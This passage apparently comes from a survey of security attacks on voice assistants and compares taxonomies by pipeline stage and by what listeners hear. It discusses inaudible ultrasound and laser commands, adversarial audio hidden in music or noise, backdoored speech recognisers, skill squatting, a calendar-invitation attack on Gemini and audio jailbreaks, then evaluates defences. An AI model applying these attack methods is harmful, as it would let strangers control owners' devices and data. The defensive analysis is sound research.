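In the table, confidence is lower where the answer depends on an unknown fact about the device or on a disputed definition of a stage's task.

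| Case | Stage or stages at fault | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Burger King advertisement | None; missing authorisation | High |
| Command shouted to Siri from outside | Audio to identity if the device checked the voice; otherwise none, with authorisation missing | Low |
| Dollhouse remark on television | Audio to text or text to intent | Low |
| Alexa versus Alexa | None; missing authorisation | Medium |
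| Phone malware playing a synthetic command, with no voice check | None; missing authorisation | High |
| Phone malware replaying the owner's voice to pass a voice check | Audio to identity | High |
| Malware feeding a file into the microphone's input | Outside the four, in the operating system | Medium |
| Ultrasound carrying a cloned voice past a voice check | Sound to audio, then audio to identity | High |
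| One recording that deceives both recognisers | Audio to text and audio to identity | High |
| Lyexa | Sound to audio | Medium |
| Another phrase mistaken for the wake word | Audio to text | High |
| Brief, well-timed jamming of the wake word | Audio to text | Medium |
| Noise that makes speech unintelligible to everyone | None | Medium |
| Backdoor in a speech recogniser | Audio to text, with entry through training | High |
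| Passive eavesdropping and traffic analysis | None; outside the classification | High |

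## Classifying attacks by what people hear

Perception-based classification sorts attacks by what people nearby hear. For example, people in the room could hear the Burger King advertisement, but they would not hear the same command sent by ultrasound. Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith proposed a detailed version of this classification in *A taxonomy of attacks via the speech interface* (2018), and Bispham also presents it in her 2020 thesis.

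### Six classes and a four-step scale

In an overt attack, the attacker uses words that a legitimate user might use, and anyone within earshot can understand them. In a covert attack, she disguises the command or makes it inaudible. Overt attacks form a single class, plain speech, while covert attacks fall into five: silence, noise, music, nonsense and missense.

The standard example of noise is the garbled speech in *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016). Nonsense includes made-up words and real words in a meaningless order, while missense is an ordinary sentence unrelated to the command.

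Ji's slides for the Zhejiang University course use a shorter scale, running from the most to the least noticeable attacks. People understand normal speech. They cannot understand an unintelligible attack, although the machine can recognize it. In an imperceptible attack, such as a command hidden in a song, people understand something different from what the machine recognizes. People cannot hear an inaudible attack. The table matches this scale to Bispham's classes.

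| Bispham's class | What a person hears | Example | Step on Ji's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | The command | Burger King advertisement | Normal |
| Noise | Sound that does not resemble meaningful speech | Hidden Voice Commands | Unintelligible |
| Nonsense | Speech without meaning | Made-up words that rhyme with "turn on light" | Unintelligible |
| Music | A song or instrumental piece | CommanderSong | Imperceptible |
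| Missense | An unrelated sentence | A remark about class that the recogniser transcribes as "open the door" | Imperceptible |
| Silence | Nothing | DolphinAttack | Inaudible |

"Imperceptible" describes the command, since everyone can hear the song. The scale is also a better measure of how well people understand a command than of how likely they are to notice something odd. Nextgov's *The Demon Voice That Can Control Your Smartphone* (2017) compared the garbled commands of Carlini and colleagues to the voice of a fearsome demon. In a quiet kitchen, such a voice would probably attract more attention than a normal sentence from a television.

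Ji presents all four steps under speech recognition, including DolphinAttack, although his list of vulnerable conversions has a separate entry for the microphone. The scale therefore describes what a listener hears and does not identify the stage at fault.

### How the classes line up with the stages

The next table sorts attacks by both classifications. A dash marks a combination without a clear example, though it may still be possible.

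| What people hear | Sound to audio | Audio to text | Audio to identity | Text to intent | No stage at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech | — | — | Replayed or cloned voice of the owner | — | Burger King advertisement |
| Silence | DolphinAttack, Light Commands | Backdoor with an ultrasonic trigger | Cloned voice sent by ultrasound (second error) | — | — |
| Noise | — | Hidden Voice Commands | Distorted speech that passes a voice check | — | — |
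| Music | — | CommanderSong | — | — | — |
| Nonsense | — | Made-up words that rhyme with a command | — | Shown only on written text | — |
| Missense | — | Remark about class transcribed as "open the door" | — | "I have spent my life doing this", taken as a request for transactions | — |

The entry for distorted speech comes from Abdullah and colleagues, who aimed their noise-like commands at speaker recognition as well as speech recognition. The entry for nonsense under text to intent refers to an attack, cited by Bispham, on software that judges the sentiment of written text. She knew of no equivalent against a voice assistant.

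Bispham's thesis includes its own mapping of the classes to the parts of an assistant. She matches silence to voice capture, and noise and music to speech recognition. Nonsense and missense can each exploit either speech recognition or language understanding. She links plain speech to a more general weakness, the difficulty of controlling who can make sounds near a device.

The table matches this alignment except in two places. First, a backdoor with an ultrasonic trigger is silent but can corrupt the recogniser instead of the microphone. Second, Bispham's alignment has no entry for speaker recognition, so it lacks the table's entire audio-to-identity column.

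The silence category closely matches the voice capture stage, because a microphone recording should not contain a spoken command that nobody in the room could have heard, whatever physical method put it there. Bispham lists five attacks under silence, including one that uses radio waves and one that uses a laser, and places them all at voice capture.

However, an attack on the microphone is not always silent. A powerful ultrasonic loudspeaker can leak audible speech, and some young people can hear the near-ultrasound that NUIT uses.

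### Why identity attacks fit badly

If a loudspeaker plays "open the garage door" in a clone of the owner's voice, a person nearby hears a clear command, so the attack is classed as plain speech, like a neighbour shouting through the window. This class does not separate the clone, which is designed to defeat a voice check, from the shout, which succeeds if the assistant has no such check.

*Attack and Defence Modelling for Attacks via the Speech Interface* (Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, 2019) discusses voice spoofing only as a weakness of voice authentication, which it lists among the defences. It also describes overt attacks as easy for a consciously present user to detect. That is less certain when the attack uses a cloned voice. The owner would know that she had not spoken, but her husband in the next room might hear her voice and suspect nothing.

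The classes describe the words people hear but not whose voice they seem to hear. Adding the voice would separate attacks that the stages group together. For example, a good voice clone and an adversarial example aimed at the speaker score both corrupt the audio-to-identity stage. The clone makes both the husband and the assistant mistake the voice for the owner's. With the adversarial example, the assistant still identifies the speaker as the owner, but the husband may hear a stranger, and only the stranger's voice is likely to alarm him.

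Other attacks do not fit the scheme because the attacker makes no sound. In skill squatting, the only speech is the user's own request. Bispham likewise does not count LipFuzzer's misspoken skill names as a sound-based attack, because it relies on users' mistakes. The calendar invitation that took over Gemini is also silent, but grouping it with DolphinAttack would be misleading. Jamming uses sound but does not fit either, because it has no hidden command for a listener to miss. Bispham's claim that her taxonomy is complete therefore holds only for attacks that deliver a command through the speech interface.

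### Are the perceptual classes more stable?

Bispham chose perception because she expected the classes to stay the same while the technical weaknesses behind them changed. For example, she suggested that future assistants might learn from users' feedback, and attackers could then train them to respond wrongly to harmless sentences. This would still be missense, but the weakness would lie in dialogue management, the component that decides what the assistant does next.

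Audio-language models support her argument, although they changed assistants in a different way. When a single model turns audio directly into an action, it can be hard to say whether an attack corrupted the transcript or the intent. People still hear a song when it contains a hidden command, however the model processes the audio.

The list of classes may be stable, but the same attack method can fall into more than one of them. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 method can hide a command in either music or speech, as Android Police (2018) reported, and Bispham's own table lists their work under both music and missense. To switch from music to speech, the attacker only has to start with a different recording. The calculation and the recogniser stay the same, and the error is in the audio-to-text stage both times, so the stage is the more stable label in this case.

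An attack's class can also depend on the listener. Bispham suggests that an attacker could use a sentence in one language that an assistant mistakes for a command in another. The sentence would be missense to people who understand its language and nonsense to everyone else. One participant in her first listening test wrote down a nonsense version of "Hey Google" as the French words "Je du blanc". What counts as nonsense also changes over time, as new words enter a language and old ones disappear.

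In Bispham's larger experiment on nonsense commands, groups of six people listened to commands in which she had replaced some or all of the words. Several clips divided a group evenly, with three people hearing no meaning and three hearing part of the command. Bispham says that every attack belongs to exactly one class, but these clips fit that claim only if one decides whose hearing determines the class. For most clips, she used the majority's answer.

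Ambiguous words, such as "dough" in Bispham's banking test, cause the same problem. She left such substitutions out of her later tests because some people would still recognize the command.

### Do the classes group unlike attacks?

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *Sok: Comprehensive Security Overview, Challenges, and Future Directions of Voice-Controlled Systems* that classifying attacks by perception or by component can group technically different methods together. They point out that DolphinAttack and Hidden Voice Commands have both been called voice-synthesis attacks, although DolphinAttack exploits the microphone and Hidden Voice Commands exploits the processing of the recording.

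This example does not count against Bispham's taxonomy, which places DolphinAttack under silence and Hidden Voice Commands under noise. Ji's scale also separates them. "Voice synthesis" describes how an attacker produces a signal, not what a person hears. Xu and colleagues use the term for both kinds of attack but assign them to different layers of the assistant.

The missense class is a better example because it contains both Carlini and Wagner's remark about class, which the recogniser mistranscribes, and Bispham's "I have spent my life doing this", which the language understanding stage misinterprets. A person nearby hears both as ordinary sentences unrelated to the command.

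A more accurate recogniser would stop Carlini and Wagner's attack but not Bispham's. To stop hers, developers have to improve how the assistant interprets words in context. The objection is therefore right about missense, even though Xu and colleagues' example does not show it.

The grouping is a fault for some purposes but not others. A family trying to recognise an attack hears the same clue in both cases, an odd remark from a loudspeaker, so the technical difference hardly matters to them. A developer needs to know the difference, because they could otherwise spend months improving the wrong component.

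The plain speech category has the same problem on a larger scale, because it covers strangers' voices, recordings and voice clones. The problem is smaller for silent attacks, since most of them corrupt the same stage, but ultrasound and laser attacks still need different defences.

### Asking listeners

To classify an attack by what people hear, researchers have to test it on listeners. They may ask listeners to transcribe a clip, say whether it sounds wrong, or compare it with the original. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) describes a survey of 25 people that used all three methods. These methods measure different things, because a listener can notice a hiss without understanding a word, or fail to notice a change until she hears the original.

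Qin and colleagues tested altered speech designed to work despite simulated room echoes. In one version, they also used auditory masking to make the changes less noticeable to listeners.

| Question | Clean recording | Altered, with masking | Altered, without masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who heard noise in the clip | 6% | 83% | 100% |
| How often listeners picked out the original when comparing it with the altered clip | — | 89% | 97% |
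| How often listeners judged the altered clip different from the original | — | 71% | 95% |

When listeners compared the two altered versions, they found the masked one less distorted 91% of the time. But most people still noticed the change, although Qin and colleagues call these examples imperceptible. The results are also hard to compare across questions, because someone choosing between two clips would pick the original half the time by guessing. The 89% therefore does not mean that 89% of listeners could hear the difference.

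None of these questions establishes whether people understood the hidden command. Asking for a transcript tests this more directly, but it can underestimate what they understood. People who cannot write down a garbled command may still distinguish it from similar sounds that contain no speech. For an attack in the noise class, a blank transcript is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people heard no speech.

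### Measuring the change in the signal

Listening tests take time, so many researchers also report a signal-to-noise ratio. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, define it as

SNR = 10 log₁₀(Pₓ / Pᵥ),

where Pₓ is the average power of the original recording and Pᵥ that of the attacker's change. The result is in decibels, and a higher figure means a quieter change. At 10 dB, the change has a tenth of the recording's power, and at 0 dB it has the same power.

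Yakura and Sakuma hid three phrases in two pieces of music and played the results to DeepSpeech through a loudspeaker about half a metre away and over FM radio. The table shows the highest ratio at which each combination of phrase and music worked in all ten plays by each route.

| Hidden phrase | Bach cello suite | Owl City song |
|---|---|---|
| "hello world" | 9.3 dB | 11.8 dB |
| "open the door" | 5.3 dB | 13.4 dB |
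| "ok google" | 0.2 dB | 2.6 dB |

For "open the door", the change had about 30% of the music's power in the Bach and less than 5% in the pop song. For "ok google" in the Bach, it had about 95%. All these examples belong to the music class, but judging by these ratios, some would be much easier to notice than others.

The ratio is only a rough guide to what people hear, because it averages power over the whole clip. A brief click in an otherwise unchanged recording adds little average power but is easy to hear, while masking can hide a much stronger change.

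Researchers have tried measures that are closer to human hearing. *Dompteur* (2021) presents a defence that forces attackers to make audible changes. The paper estimates how noticeable the changes were using a segmental ratio, which averages the results for short sections of the recording. It then checks the estimate with a MUSHRA test, in which listeners compare several versions of a clip, including a deliberately poor one called the anchor, with the unaltered original and rate them. The test confirmed that people could hear the changes.

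PESQ, another measure, simulates the human auditory system. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses PESQ and the signal-to-noise ratio but acknowledges that nobody knows how closely they match what people hear. In the listening study from *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), people's ratings of speech with added noise gradually improved as the noise became quieter. This supports using the ratio to compare versions of one attack, but a hiss and a distorted song with the same ratio may not be equally noticeable.

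*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) reports a much larger test. Two hundred volunteers, 50 of them with a musical background, judged 18,000 pairs of original and altered ten-second clips, with at least five people rating each pair. The researchers compared these ratings with existing measures and concluded that they needed a model that better reflected human judgement.

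### The effect of setting and warning

The volunteers in the 2025 study used their own good headphones in quiet rooms. Someone cooking dinner with the radio on would probably notice less. If listeners in a quiet room miss a change, that is good evidence that people at home would miss it too, but a distracted person might also miss changes that those listeners hear.

Small features of a test can also affect the answers. The 25 people in the 2023 survey were friends and colleagues of the researchers, and some may have known what to listen for. The online player also showed a small picture of each clip's waveform, so participants could have noticed some changes by sight.

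Warning listeners about a hidden command makes them more likely to find it. According to Nextgov, Carlini and colleagues tried to avoid this by recruiting listeners through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a service for hiring people to do small tasks online. Yakura and Sakuma instead gave listeners more information in three steps, asking first whether anything sounded abnormal, then whether they could hear any words, and finally which of eight phrases was hidden in the clip. Nobody reported hearing the hidden phrase. Answers to the last question need careful interpretation, because one guess in eight would be right by chance.

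Bispham's larger experiment gave participants fewer clues at the start. They first heard a command with every word replaced, then versions with more and more of the real words, and finally the plain command. Nearly all found no meaning in the fully altered commands, and most recognised part of the command once only two words were altered. This order helps show how much disguise an attack needs. However, by the later clips, participants had already heard several versions of the same command, which may have helped them recognise it.

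A person at home also has clues that these tests leave out. The assistant may light up or answer aloud, so its owner can notice an attack in the silence class without hearing the command. An attacker can try to prevent this, as in SurfingAttack, where the first command turned the phone's volume down. The attack's perceptual class stays the same either way, because it depends only on the sound that goes into the assistant.

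## Other ways of dividing the pipeline

Researchers who sort attacks by technical weakness disagree about where one part of a voice assistant ends and the next begins. For example, one survey classifies made-up words that trigger a command as an attack on signal preparation, while another classifies them as an attack on the language model.

### Four schemes

Chen and colleagues label each attack with the module it exploits: the transmission channel (the air and the room), the sensor, pre-processing, the acoustic model, or the language model together with the model that interprets the words. They cover only speech recognition, leaving out speaker verification, attacks through the operating system and privacy leaks. One of their aims was to find neglected areas. Of the 46 studies in their table of attacks, 24 target the acoustic model and only four target the language or understanding model.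 They suggest this is because the usual way of calculating adversarial examples is hard to apply to most language models.

The transmission channel is an odd category because no part of the assistant fails there. Chen and colleagues use it for Yakura and Sakuma's altered music, which had to work when played aloud in a room. CommanderSong had to do the same, but Chen and colleagues' table lists it under the acoustic model, even though the recogniser made the error in both cases.

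Xu and colleagues use four layers. The physical layer covers the air and the microphone, and the preprocessing layer cleans the signal and extracts its features. The kernel layer recognises words, speakers and intents, and the service layer replies and runs third-party skills. Xu and colleagues divide adversarial examples between the preprocessing and kernel layers. An attack belongs to preprocessing if the attacker calculated the change through the features, as Yakura and Sakuma did, and to the kernel if the attacker changed the waveform directly, as in CommanderSong. However, the finished attack is an ordinary recording either way, so this division describes the attacker's method more than a flaw in the assistant.

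In *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) simply divide attacks between speech recognition and speaker identification.

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues organise their 2020 survey by threat model. They record what the attacker wants, what she knows, how many queries she needs, how the sound reaches the device, and whether people hear nothing, noise or a clean recording. They also distinguish optimisation attacks, which calculate a change to the audio, from signal-processing attacks, which exploit differences between human hearing and feature extraction. They class everything else, including attacks on the microphone, as miscellaneous. They add a no-box attacker, who knows nothing about the system's components, to the usual white-, grey- and black-box attackers. Their example is a caller who has no access to a surveillance system that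 transcribes phone calls but wants to defeat it.

### The same four attacks in each scheme

| Scheme | DolphinAttack | Hidden Voice Commands | Nonsense words | Skill squatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, with the working rule | Sound to audio | Audio to text | Audio to text | Audio to text if the names differ by a speech sound; text to intent for homophones and longer names |
| Chen and colleagues | Sensor | Pre-processing (black-box version); acoustic model (white-box version) | Language or understanding model | Language or understanding model |
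| Xu and colleagues | Physical layer | Preprocessing layer | Preprocessing layer | Service layer |
| Li and colleagues | Both recognisers | Not covered; similar attacks under both recognisers | Not covered | Speech recognition |
| Abdullah, Warren and colleagues | Miscellaneous; inaudible, black-box | Noisy; optimisation (white-box version) or miscellaneous (black-box version) | Not covered | Outside the survey's scope |

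DolphinAttack is the easiest attack to place. Chen and colleagues put it at the microphone, as do Xu and colleagues and the four-stage classification. The two groups differ only in terminology. Chen and colleagues count ultrasound among transduction attacks, while Xu and colleagues use that term only for light and electromagnetic waves. Li and colleagues have no category for the microphone, so their tables list the attack under both recognisers, which receive the same corrupted recording.

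Abdullah, Warren and colleagues believed that DolphinAttack would not work against speaker identification but marked Light Commands as effective against it. This distinction is hard to justify, because ultrasound can carry a recording of the owner's voice just as a laser can.

The disagreement about Hidden Voice Commands arises mainly because Carlini and colleagues presented two attacks, a black-box one that started from a command's features and a white-box one that required full knowledge of the recogniser. Chen and colleagues assign the two attacks to different modules, while Xu and colleagues keep them together. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues call the black-box attack miscellaneous, although it fits their description of a signal-processing attack. Li and colleagues do not cite the study, and their "hidden command" category is broader because it includes barely noticeable changes to otherwise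 normal recordings.

Nonsense words are harder to place. Xu and colleagues assign them to preprocessing because feature extraction discards information, so a made-up word can have features similar to those of a real one. But they also write that the assistant's "voice model" corrected the odd sounds, and they place the models that turn sounds into words in the kernel layer. In tests by Bispham and colleagues, Google Assistant revised words it had already transcribed. The information lost in feature extraction cannot explain this alone, which suggests that the language model matters more. That loss may still explain why the command was a plausible match.

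Chen and colleagues' choice of the language model is therefore better supported, but their category also includes the interpretation of a finished transcript, so it spans both audio to text and text to intent. They give a single label to Bispham and colleagues' 2019 paper, which covers both nonsense words, where the transcript is wrong, and missense sentences, where it may be right. Chen and colleagues also write that attacks in this category typically do not aim to make people and machines perceive different things. This is true of skill squatting, but nonsense words are meant to do that.

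Xu and colleagues put skill squatting in the service layer because the attacker publishes a third-party skill. But in their account, the kernel layer interprets the user's intent before the service layer responds, so choosing the wrong skill could equally be a kernel error. Li and colleagues put the attack under speech recognition, even for the example "capital one please", where every word of the transcript is correct. They have only two categories, and the other fits no better.

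Abdullah, Warren and colleagues exclude skill squatting because, they say, it relies on homophones, such as "flour" and "flower", and exploits no specific part of the pipeline. Most of the predictable errors that Kumar and colleagues found were not homophones, so this reason applies to only some skill squatting attacks.

### Weaknesses that speech and speaker recognition share

Xu and colleagues object to studying speech recognition and speaker recognition separately. They argue that the two produce different outputs but work on similar principles and have similar weaknesses. A designer who looks at each in isolation may overlook an attack that affects both.

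Abdullah, Warren and colleagues point out that speech recognisers and speaker identification systems differ mainly in the last step, when a speech recogniser has to assemble words. An attack on a step they share should therefore work against both. The garbled speech from the 2019 study did, and so did a 2021 attack by some of the same researchers that altered only a few frames of a recording. According to Li and colleagues, the 2021 attack caused errors in both transcripts and speaker identities 100% of the time.

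Adversarial examples also show some overlap between attacks on speech recognisers and attacks on speaker models. Xu and colleagues list one method that succeeded in 87.7% of attempts on five speech recognisers and 99.2% on two speaker models when the attacker supplied audio files. When the audio was played over the air, the rates were 43.3% and 35.8%.

But even when a method works on both systems, the attacker normally has to recalculate the change for each target, so one recording may not fool both. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues go further and write that an attack on speech recognition can generally be used "wholesale" against speaker identification. For adversarial examples, their own table provides little support for this claim. They asked other researchers about their attacks, and the teams behind CommanderSong, Devil's Whisper and Qin and colleagues' method replied that they had not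 tested speaker identification and did not expect the attacks to work on it.

It is also useful to keep the two apart because errors in their outputs have different consequences. After a transcription error, the assistant may do something nobody asked for, whereas after an identity error it does what the speaker asked, but with somebody else's privileges. If a burglar says "open the garage door" and the assistant takes him for the owner, a more accurate transcript would not help.

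The defences differ too. Li and colleagues list nine for speech recognition and eight for speaker recognition. The only one on both lists is the set of measures that Zhang and colleagues proposed against DolphinAttack. The other seven for speaker recognition all defend against spoofing. Li and colleagues also report that FAKEBOB, a 2021 attack on speaker recognition, defeated four defences against adversarial attacks on speech recognition.

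These lists probably exaggerate the separation, because Li and colleagues chose a few representative studies and sorted them by the attack they address. One defence for speaker recognition relies on a speech recogniser. Its developers found that the recogniser made two to three times as many word errors on synthetic voices as on natural ones, and used this difference to detect fakes. The method would fail against a synthetic voice that the recogniser transcribes as accurately as a real one.

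Xu and colleagues therefore have a good case for studying the two recognisers together, but a weaker one for giving both recognisers' errors the same label. Their objection also applies less to the four-stage classification than to Li and colleagues' scheme. A microphone fault occurs before the pipeline forks, so it needs only one label. However, the four stages split feature extraction, which often serves both recognisers, so they can hide a weakness there.

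One remedy is to record the overlap separately. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: A Study of the Security on Voice Processing Systems*, describe a pipeline of four blocks but label attacks by properties such as their consequences and the knowledge they require. They call an attack "universal" if it works against both speech and speaker recognition. Of 18 studies, they label ten as universal and one more as both universal and specific. Chen and colleagues use "universal" differently, for a single disturbance that works when added to any recording.

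### Matching the scheme to the task

If an assistant opens the garage door after a burst of noise in a video, Chen and colleagues' modules are the most useful for an engineer who has to locate the flaw. She can compare the noise with a normal spoken command at each step and find where the two become hard to distinguish. If both produce the same features, retraining the acoustic model is unlikely to help. This comparison requires access to the recogniser's internals, which outside researchers testing Alexa or Siri lack. They can still apply the four stages if they can see the transcript and the resulting action.

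Abdullah, Warren and colleagues' scheme is better for judging who could have carried out the attack. An attack that requires full knowledge of the model and direct file input poses little threat to a smart speaker in a kitchen, but a black-box attack over the air is more worrying. Their table has many gaps, though, and gives the number of queries for only five of 18 attacks. It also lists a preparation time of 32 hours for the black-box version of Hidden Voice Commands, which is probably an error, because Xu and colleagues and the 2019 study of garbled speech give that figure for the white-box version.

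Such comparisons also go out of date. *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (Wang, Yan et al., 2023) notes that continual improvements to voice control systems have reduced the impact of many published attacks. An attack listed in any of these schemes may therefore no longer work.

Xu and colleagues' layers are convenient for assigning responsibility within a product because they roughly match the work of different teams: microphone hardware, signal processing, recognition models and the skill store. This also makes their placement of skill squatting more reasonable, since the store's operator can reject a misleading name regardless of which model selected the wrong skill.

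*A Survey on Amazon Alexa Attack Surfaces* (Yanyan Li et al., 2021) covers more of the product by following voice data through collection, transmission, processing and storage, and identifies six attack surfaces along that path. Its scheme can also classify stolen recordings and intercepted traffic, which fall outside the four stages. The simpler division between speech and speaker recognition is best suited to customers.

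### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

In their 2025 survey, Kamel and colleagues combine elements of two of these schemes. They focus on voice authentication, like the speaker branch of Li and colleagues' survey, but classify threats partly by the attacker's knowledge and the delivery channel, as Abdullah, Warren and colleagues do. They also give data poisoning its own category. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues left it out in 2020 because they knew of no poisoning attacks on speech systems.

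*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) adapts the idea of layers to models that take audio directly. It groups attacks by the layer at which the attacker intervenes: semantic, acoustic, signal or embedding. In a semantic attack, the attacker changes the content of the speech, for example by putting a harmful request inside a story or surrounding it with harmless material. The survey covers jailbreaks rather than commands to household assistants, but its layers could describe attacks on both. They do not replace a classification by error, because knowing what the attacker changed does not establish what the model got wrong. For example, a semantic attack can succeed even if the model recognises every word.

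## Choosing and testing defences with the classification

The main practical argument for classifying attacks by stage is that a designer who knows which stage an attack corrupts also knows where to put a defence. At the least, the designer can rule out defences that cannot work. For example, a second speech recogniser is useless against DolphinAttack because the microphone gives both recognisers the same clear recording of the command.

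Knowing which stage an attack corrupts is not enough to choose a defence, because the stage does not determine a defence's cost, usability or security. According to its abstract, *A Survey on Voice Assistant Security* compares countermeasures on these three criteria and groups them by defensive strategy rather than by component.

### One smart speaker on a fixed budget

Suppose a manufacturer is designing a smart speaker for the kitchen. Anyone can use it to open the garage door, but it reads out the calendar only when it recognises the owner's voice. It also opens third-party skills by name. The manufacturer wants to stop five attacks:

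- a command to open the door, sent by ultrasound
- the same command hidden in a song
- a request for the calendar in a clone of the owner's voice
- a malicious skill with "please" in its name
- a television actor who tells the assistant to open the door

The budget covers three measures of equal cost. The table shows the attacks that remain if the manufacturer buys the measures stage by stage and each one works perfectly.

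| Measure added | Attack it stops | Attacks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of signals from several microphones | Ultrasound | Song, clone, skill, television |
| Second recogniser that checks the transcript | Song | Clone, skill, television |
| Anti-spoofing classifier for calendar requests | Clone | Skill, television |

Vetting skill names instead of adding a second recogniser would replace one gap in protection with another. More accurate conversions would not stop the television actor either, because every stage works correctly when he speaks. To choose between measures, the manufacturer has to estimate how often each attack will happen and how much harm it will do. Knowing the stage does not help with either estimate.

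Real defences also miss some attacks on the stage they protect. Anti-spoofing classifiers miss many voice clones made by unfamiliar systems, and Xu and colleagues note that comparing microphone signals does not detect ultrasound that arrives through a solid surface.

Now suppose the owner has to use her phone to approve every request for the door or the calendar. This would stop every attack except the malicious skill. If the manufacturer also vetted skill names, it would cover all five attacks and have a third of the budget left. However, the owner would have to reach for her phone every time she opened the door.

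### Checking that a living person spoke

Liveness detection also works across stages, because most attackers use a loudspeaker instead of a live voice. *Void* (Ahmed, Kwak and colleagues, 2020) detects loudspeakers from how a recording's power spreads across frequencies. In one example, about 70% of a live voice's power lay below 1 kHz, while a phone's loudspeaker spread the same share over frequencies up to about 4 kHz. Better loudspeakers distort the sound less, so Void also examines the peaks at low frequencies, because a live voice has more of them there.

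Void detected 100% of inaudible commands, 99.7% of garbled ones and 90.2% of synthetic voices, although these attacks corrupt three different stages. For replayed speech, its equal error rate was 0.3% on the developers' own recordings but 11.6% on a public collection. Engineers at a large company with its own voice assistant told Void's developers that a usable detector needs an equal error rate of about 10% or less and a delay of less than a tenth of a second. Combining Void with standard speech features reduced the 11.6% rate to 8.7%. At that rate, the detector would still refuse nearly two commands a day from an owner who gave 20.

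CaField, which Yan, Long and colleagues (2019), in *The Catcher in the Field*, designed for phones, examines how sound spreads through the space around its source. A person's mouth, head and torso send out each frequency in a different pattern from a loudspeaker's membrane and case. Two microphones sample this pattern at two points, and for each frequency the software computes

fieldprint = log(Y₁ / Y₂),

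where Y₁ and Y₂ are the strengths of the signal at the two microphones. If the first microphone receives a tone at twice the strength of the second, the value is log₁₀ 2, or 0.30, and it stays the same if the person speaks louder. The words largely cancel out too, because both microphones receive the same sentence. The owner can therefore enrol with one set of commands and use others later.

The team recorded 2,000 commands from 20 people and replayed each one through eight loudspeakers. A conventional speaker verification system accepted 65.4% of the replays. CaField had an equal error rate of 0.85% on the replays and 1.84% when it had to tell the owner from other people.

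In return, the owner has to hold the phone in roughly the same way each time. In a 12-day test, one participant who held the phone beside the head had no commands rejected on nine days and 3.3% to 13.3% rejected on the other three. CaField also rejected commands from two people who enrolled in a meeting room and then spoke elsewhere, 5% of them outdoors and 18% in a toilet stall. The tests did not include an attacker who records the owner in stereo and plays a separate channel to each microphone. Yan and colleagues consider such recordings hard to obtain.

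Meng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, point out that CaField struggles beyond 40 cm, which makes it unsuitable for a smart speaker across the room. Their system, ArrayID, uses the ring of microphones found in many smart speakers. It measures how much the signal varies around the ring, which depends less on where the user stands. ArrayID classified 99.84% of recordings correctly in the team's collection and 97.78% in another. The best results from CaField and Void on the same collections were 98.81% and 84.37%.

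Passive liveness checks don't stop skill squatting, because the owner makes the request in person. Xu and colleagues also judge that detectors of loudspeaker distortion miss attacks that use lasers or radio signals, which reach the microphone without a loudspeaker. They recommend combining passive liveness detection with stricter vetting of skills.

### Second devices, confirmation and limits

A second device can check whether the owner is the person speaking. VAuth uses a sensor in glasses, earbuds or a necklace to pick up the vibrations that speech causes in the wearer's body. Ahmed and colleagues put its detection rate at about 97%. VAuth should reject ultrasound, songs and cloned voices, but the owner has to buy and wear the sensor, and guests without one cannot use the assistant.

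Other checks require less of the user but work in fewer situations. *Protecting Voice Controlled Systems Using Sound Source Identification Based on Acoustic Cues* (Gong and Poellabauer, 2018) reports that a phone's magnetometer can detect the magnet in a loudspeaker only within 10 cm. Gong and Poellabauer also object to using Wi-Fi to detect motion, because people do not always move detectably when they give a command.

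Confirmation protects the owner only if an attacker cannot supply it. Gong and Poellabauer played a synthetic female voice to a man's Amazon Echo. The voice asked for a laptop and said "yes" twice, and Alexa ordered one for $350. Google Home refused purchases over $100 but ordered paper towels for $15. After the researchers switched on voice recognition, Alexa still accepted the order. Google Home rejected the female voice but accepted a recording of the owner.

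In a challenge-response check, the user has to say something that the attacker cannot record in advance, such as a random number repeated within a few seconds. A prepared guess at a three-digit number would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. But an attacker who can hear the question, as in SurfingAttack, could generate the right answer. Approval on a phone avoids this problem because the answer travels by a different route. Both methods add a step for the user.

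Google's $100 limit capped the loss from each purchase but did not prevent the attack. Such a limit needs no detector, so it has no error rate and works whichever stage the attack begins at. *Alexa Protect me from cyber fraud*, from CSIRO, the Australian science agency that helped develop Void, goes further and advises people to avoid using voice assistants for purchases or authorisations, though they then lose the convenience of doing these things by voice.

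### Attack and defence as a loop

Bispham and colleagues organise defences using a model from military strategy, in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts. An attacker tries to take control of the assistant's loop while continuing her own. The table shows where their 2019 paper places attacks and defences.

| Step | Part of the assistant | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
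| Observe | Microphone | Plain speech, silence | User's presence, access control, checks on the signal, voice authentication |
| Orient | Speech recognition and language understanding | Noise, music, nonsense, missense | Confidence thresholds, restricted language, detectors of known attacks or unusual input |
| Decide | Dialogue management | None | None |
| Act | Reply or physical action | None | None |

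Each defence at the second step has a weakness. A detector trained on Hidden Voice Commands caught 99.8% of them, but an attacker can design new sounds to evade it. A restricted language, in which every permitted sentence has only one meaning, could stop missense attacks, but people could no longer speak naturally to the assistant.

The loop is a coarser guide than the four stages because it combines speech recognition with language understanding, but it shows how one turn leads to the next. In one incident, a Google Home's spoken answer triggered a nearby Echo, whose reply triggered the Google Home again, and so on without end. A defence may therefore have to check every turn. Gong and Poellabauer found that both assistants carried out a request even when the owner's voice alternated with a synthetic one within a conversation.

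In 2019, Bispham and colleagues saw no scope for defences at the third step because dialogue management followed fixed rules, but they suggested such defences as a direction for research. Alexa's spoken confirmation of purchases was arguably already a defence at this step. The confirmations that Google added to Gemini after the calendar attacks also fit here.

### Six attacks on commercial assistants

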